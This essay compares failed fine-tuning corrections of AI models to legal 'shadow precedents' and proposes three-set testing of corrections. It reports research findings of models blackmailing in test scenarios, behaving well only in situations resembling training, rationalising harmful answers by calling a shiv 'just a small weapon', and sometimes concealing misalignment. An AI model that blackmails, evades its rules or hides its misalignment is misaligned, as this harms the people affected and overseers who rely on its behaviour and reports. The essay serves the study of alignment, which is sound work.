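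Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test scenarios can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

Teaching the company's principles through documents and stories had a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the test scenarios. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In related runs the improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so did not work against it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes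 a hypothesis about the reverse effect, called self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models trained on many accounts of malicious AI come to behave like the AIs described.

These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the responses with better explanations were also more thoughtful in other ways. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, misalignment was 19 per cent, nearly as bad as with no training. It is hard to tell how much of that step's benefit came from better reasons and how much from better advice. The company also ran the tests on its own models, mostly smaller ones.

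In a cleaner comparison, Anthropic kept the examples identical and changed only the reasons, using a toy problem about cheese. Researchers trained each model on documents that gave one of two explanations for a preference between cheeses, then fine-tuned all the models on the same preferences, which fitted both explanations. The models' choices on other subjects, such as art and transport, reflected different values, largely determined by the explanation each had received. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports, from three small-scale tests, that training on the reason for a behaviour also makes the behaviour itself carry over better.

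Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit when later rewards worked against the rules. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, and the second said only that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third used one rule, to favour America, to justify the other four. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. Models trained on each of the three constitutions had similar rates of harmful answers. This is consistent with the cheese experiment, which tested how a preference spreads when nothing works against it. American interests are an odd reason for not helping people make weapons, and a more convincing reason might have worked better.

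The models with a constitution usually reached their harmful answers by reasoning that the rules did not cover the request. This written reasoning appeared in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same rewards. In response to a request about a shiv, an improvised knife, one model reasoned that the rule did not apply because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Reminding the models of their constitution did not return their refusals to the earlier level.

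## Where courts and trained models are alike and where they differ

Some failed corrections to AI models follow the same pattern as a shadow precedent. In a shadow precedent, Congress rejects a court's answer in one kind of case, and the court changes its answer there but keeps giving the old one in similar cases that the correction did not cover. A model can respond to a developer's correction in the same way. But a court interprets the law, while a model's parameters may contain nothing we could fairly call an interpretation.

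Justice Rehnquist's published opinion explains why General Electric won in 1976, and the lower courts that kept using his reasoning could quote it. A developer sees only a model's bad answers and has to run experiments to work out what they have in common. The analogy is therefore more useful for describing what courts and models do than for explaining why they do it.

### Existing comparisons of law and AI

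*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest published comparison, between the American legal system and Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In this method, developers write a list of principles. A model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises the answer. The developers train a new model on the revisions, then train it further on a model's judgments about which of two answers fits a principle better.

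He and colleagues treat writing the principles as legislation, applying them to particular answers as adjudication, and adjusting the model's parameters as enforcement. They propose that developers revise their principles much as legislatures amend statutes that courts have had trouble interpreting. On this account, a new principle affects the trained model only through further judging and training, so rewriting the document alone leaves the parameters unchanged.

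*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey of research on designing AI systems to follow the law, to interpret rules as lawyers do, or to work within legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a client. Kolt and colleagues count the law's ability to change as an advantage, because when a legislature amends a statute, the target of a system trained to obey the law is updated "automatically". They add that the system still has to absorb the changes, and that developers have to keep their legal materials and tests up to date.

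The history of overrides suggests that absorbing the changes may be the harder part. Pretraining data include large collections of court opinions, so a model has probably been trained on many that apply the tests from *Sutton* and *Toyota*, including some written after Congress rejected those tests.

Neither work discusses decisions that survive an override. The parallel between shadow precedents and failed corrections is an inference from two separate bodies of research, Widiss's on courts and the recent experiments on fine-tuning. Any claim that the two phenomena have similar causes is also an inference.

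### Do the causes carry over?

A judge who has never heard of an amendment applies the old law even to the cases Congress named. Fine-tuning has no real counterpart to this, because the model does not have to find the correction for it to take effect. Something similar can happen when the system has to look up the correction in a document and the search misses it, or when a company keeps using a copy of the model from before the correction. In both situations, as with the judge, the remedy is to supply the missing information. More information would not obviously help a fine-tuned model that behaves well in chat but badly when using tools, since the training has already changed its parameters.

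Ambiguity in legislation has a much closer counterpart in training. Like the council's sentence about bicycles, a set of training examples fits more than one rule, as Anthropic's cheese experiment showed. But a judge can look for evidence of what Congress meant, whereas in fine-tuning any change to the parameters that fits the examples is enough.

Models also seem to lean the opposite way from courts when they apply a written rule, by reading it broadly. He and colleagues asked five openly available models whether responses in real chat conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They asked once without guidance, once with an instruction to read the rule narrowly and once with an instruction to read it broadly. When the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, the unguided verdict usually matched the broad one. They tried twelve ways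 of reading in all, and the models' default verdicts were least like the restrictive ones, such as the omitted-case canon, under which a court adds nothing to a text that leaves a situation out. Courts that read overrides narrowly reason much as this canon prescribes.

This finding suggests that when a fine-tuned model fails to extend a correction, the cause is probably not a general habit of reading rules narrowly. It does not predict how a correction by fine-tuning will spread, because the rules were general, such as being ethical or supporting life and liberty, and none amended an earlier rule. The models also often disagreed with one another, and for 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

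Trial judges also keep applying overridden reasoning because they must follow the Supreme Court. Fine-tuning has no equivalent of this duty, because no parameter has authority over another. Pretraining influences a fine-tuned model only as an earlier cause of its behaviour, whereas a judge can think a precedent wrong and still follow it because the law requires her to.

Deference could matter more in systems that developers build around written authority. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, ranks its rules. If a developer corrects a low-ranking rule but leaves the old reasoning in a higher one, a model that follows the ranking will keep the old behaviour. The survey also describes research on giving AI systems a store of past decisions to reason from. Such a system could develop almost literal shadow precedents. If its developer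 deleted one bad decision, later decisions that relied on it would remain, as *Baker* did after Congress rejected *Sutton*.

Some judges probably also read overrides narrowly because they dislike the policy. Kolt and colleagues write that, among other failures of current training methods, models sometimes conceal their misalignment. That would be the closest parallel to a judge who resists Congress while appearing to comply. But we don't need concealment to explain any of the experiments on narrow corrections. The model that called a shiv "just a small weapon" made an argument that would suit an evasive judge, but the rewards it had received for harmful answers are enough to explain it.

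### Reading a text and adjusting parameters

A judge who learns that Congress has rejected *Gilbert* can read the amended definition, decide that the old test is gone, and apply a new one in the next case without practice. She can also explain the change. When fine-tuning changes a model's answers, it may weaken the pattern of internal activity that helped produce the old behaviour, or it may leave that pattern largely intact and suppress its effects when a prompt resembles the training examples. The model's score on such prompts would be the same in both cases.

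In some experiments, misalignment returned after a reminder of the bad training, which fits suppression better than removal. These experiments measured the models' answers, not their internal activity, so they do not show what happened inside the models.

Judges' explanations also affect later decisions in a way that models' explanations mostly do not. Kolt and colleagues point out that in American administrative law the legality of an agency's decision depends on the reasons it gave. Similarly, later courts follow the reasons a court publishes. The judge in *Martinez* may have had private reasons for ruling against a breastfeeding employee, but another court could use only the reasons in his opinion, and an appeals court could reject them. A model can also write out its reasoning, but Kolt and colleagues call methods that rely on this "often unreliable" guides to why a system gave an answer.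 If a model's explanation misstates why it gave an answer, refuting the explanation may not change the next answer.

Developers have another advantage over Congress. Congress has to wait for someone to sue before it learns how judges will treat a situation the statute did not mention, and the answer may take decades. A developer can test a model on thousands of such situations before releasing it.

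### Three test sets for one correction

A developer could sort test cases into the three categories that Widiss and Broughman used for headnotes. This is a proposal rather than an established method, and the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer customers' messages. The shop discovers that the model will reveal a customer's home address to anyone who supplies the order number. Tests suggest that it treats knowledge of the number as proof of identity. The developer fine-tunes two versions on examples in which somebody with an order number asks for the address and the model asks for better proof. She then tests both on three sets of cases:

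- The first contains new requests for home addresses, which is the situation the correction names.
- The second contains requests that share the old reasoning. Somebody with only an order number asks for the customer's phone number, asks when a parcel will arrive, or tries to redirect it.
- The third contains unrelated questions about sizes, prices and returns, which the model should simply answer.

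In the first two sets, the right response is to ask for proof of identity. The table gives the percentage of right responses.

| Test set | Cases | Before the correction | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the correction names | 1,000 | 10% | 98% | 95% |
| Cases that share the old reasoning | 50 | 14% | 22% | 88% |
| Unrelated cases | 1,000 | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| All cases together | 2,050 | 52.5% | 95.2% | 94.8% |

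A developer who looked only at the first row, or at the total, would release version A. Its score rose by 88 points on the named cases but by only 8 on cases with the same reasoning. Version B's scores rose by 85 and 74 points. This difference barely affects the total because fewer than one in forty of the cases come from the second set. Customers' messages may come in very different proportions. If the shop received 1,000 requests of each of the first two kinds, version A would mishandle 800 of them and version B 170.

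The third set tests for the opposite mistake, demanding proof of identity when it isn't needed, such as when a customer asks about shoe sizes. A version that demanded proof from everybody would score 100 per cent on the first two sets and zero on the third.

The hardest part is choosing the second set. Widiss and Broughman could read the connected reasoning in the court's opinion, but the developer has to infer it. The model may have given out addresses because the messages sounded confident, not because they included an order number. The developer could check by sending the uncorrected model pairs of messages that differ only in whether they include the number, then pairs that differ only in tone. If tone matters, the second set should include messages from confident strangers who give no order number.

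The developer also can't train on the second set and keep using it as a test. Once the training examples include requests to redirect parcels, the correction covers those requests, and a high score on them is weak evidence about other situations, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. She should also repeat all three sets with the model connected to the shop's order system, because the model may respond differently to the same request when it can act on it.

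### When the corrector wanted an exception

The shop may have meant its correction only as an exception for home addresses and other sensitive matters, although the example assumes that it wanted to reject the whole idea that an order number proves identity. People who receive gifts often have an order number but no account, and the shop may be happy to tell them when the parcel will arrive. If so, the old reasoning should survive for delivery times.

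Suppose 30 of the 50 cases in the second set are about delivery times. Version A asks for proof in one of those 30 and in ten of the other 20, while version B asks in 26 of the 30 and 18 of the 20. If the shop wants its model to give out delivery times freely but ask for proof in the other cases, version A has 39 right responses out of 50 and version B has 22. Version A, which seemed to have failed, is then the better one, even though neither version has changed.

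The most serious objection to treating shadow precedents, or their counterparts in models, as errors is that neither courts nor models should extend every correction as far as its logic might go. To say that a court or model has failed to generalize a correction, one must first say what the correction meant. A low score on the second set shows that the old behaviour survived, but whether that is a fault depends on the developer's purpose.

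The objection is weaker for models than for courts, because a developer is usually still there to ask. Judges in the 1990s could not ask the Congress of 1978 what it meant, and even in 1978 its members might have given different answers. A company can write down the right response to each test case before it sees any results, which prevents it from deciding afterwards that a failure was intended. If its staff disagree about a case, they should set it aside until the company has decided what it wants. The objection also does not excuse the worst results, because no developer meant to stop blackmail in chat while permitting it with tools, just as Congress did not mean courts to keep applying *Toyota* to the ADA's definition of disability.

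Where staff disagree, the company may need to rewrite the rule before it retrains the model. He et al. tried this by having one model revise rules until another gave consistent verdicts under all twelve ways of reading them. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule forbids only responses that "promote or condone" them. Average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 (0 means complete agreement). The change probably helped with the many conversations unrelated to torture, where a harmless answer neither condones nor opposes it.

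Most of the seven people who compared the two versions of the rule saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that describes torture neutrally satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not guarantee what the rulemaker intended. A clearer correction may also be narrower, as drafters of legislative overrides have found.

### Giving a model the amended text

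Developers can also give a model written principles to consult while it is working. Kolt and colleagues report that some systems can already retrieve and reason about their specifications before answering. They suggest that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation, could require a model to obey particular laws, and that search tools could supply current legal texts. Changing a prompt is usually much cheaper than retraining the model.

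*How Courts Do — And Don't — Respond to Statutory Overrides* (Widiss, 2020) advises courts to begin their research with the statute's own words instead of a court's interpretation of them. Putting the amended principles in a model's prompt is similar, because the model then has the current text in every case, including cases that no training example covered. The experiments on edited facts give some reason to expect this to help, since stating a new fact in the prompt worked better than editing it into the model.

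Courts and models differ on Widiss's second rule, which frees lower courts from the old interpretation. An instruction cannot remove a model's earlier training, because the parameters behind the old behaviour also process the new text. The closest legal parallel may be *Morgan v. Goodwill*, in which the judge quoted the new provision and then applied the old test. Similarly, after researchers rewarded models for breaking their constitution, reminding the models of it did not fully restore their refusals. Reminders might work better in ordinary use, without such rewards.

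Much also depends on what the text says. "Do not give a home address to someone who has only an order number" is as narrow as the council's sentence about bicycles. "An order number does not prove who someone is" contradicts the reason behind the mistake, and a model could apply it to phone numbers and redirected parcels without further examples. The shop can add an exception for delivery times if it wants one.

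A written principle, like a statute, can still leave room for disagreement. A study by He and colleagues found that telling models how to interpret a rule generally made their verdicts more consistent, but the best instruction varied from rule to rule. The study did not compare models that had an amended rule in the prompt with models fine-tuned on examples of it. The shop's developer could make that comparison by running the three test sets on the original model with the new principle in its prompt, and on version A with and without it. If version A handled redirected parcels properly only when the principle was in the prompt, the shop would have to include it in every conversation.
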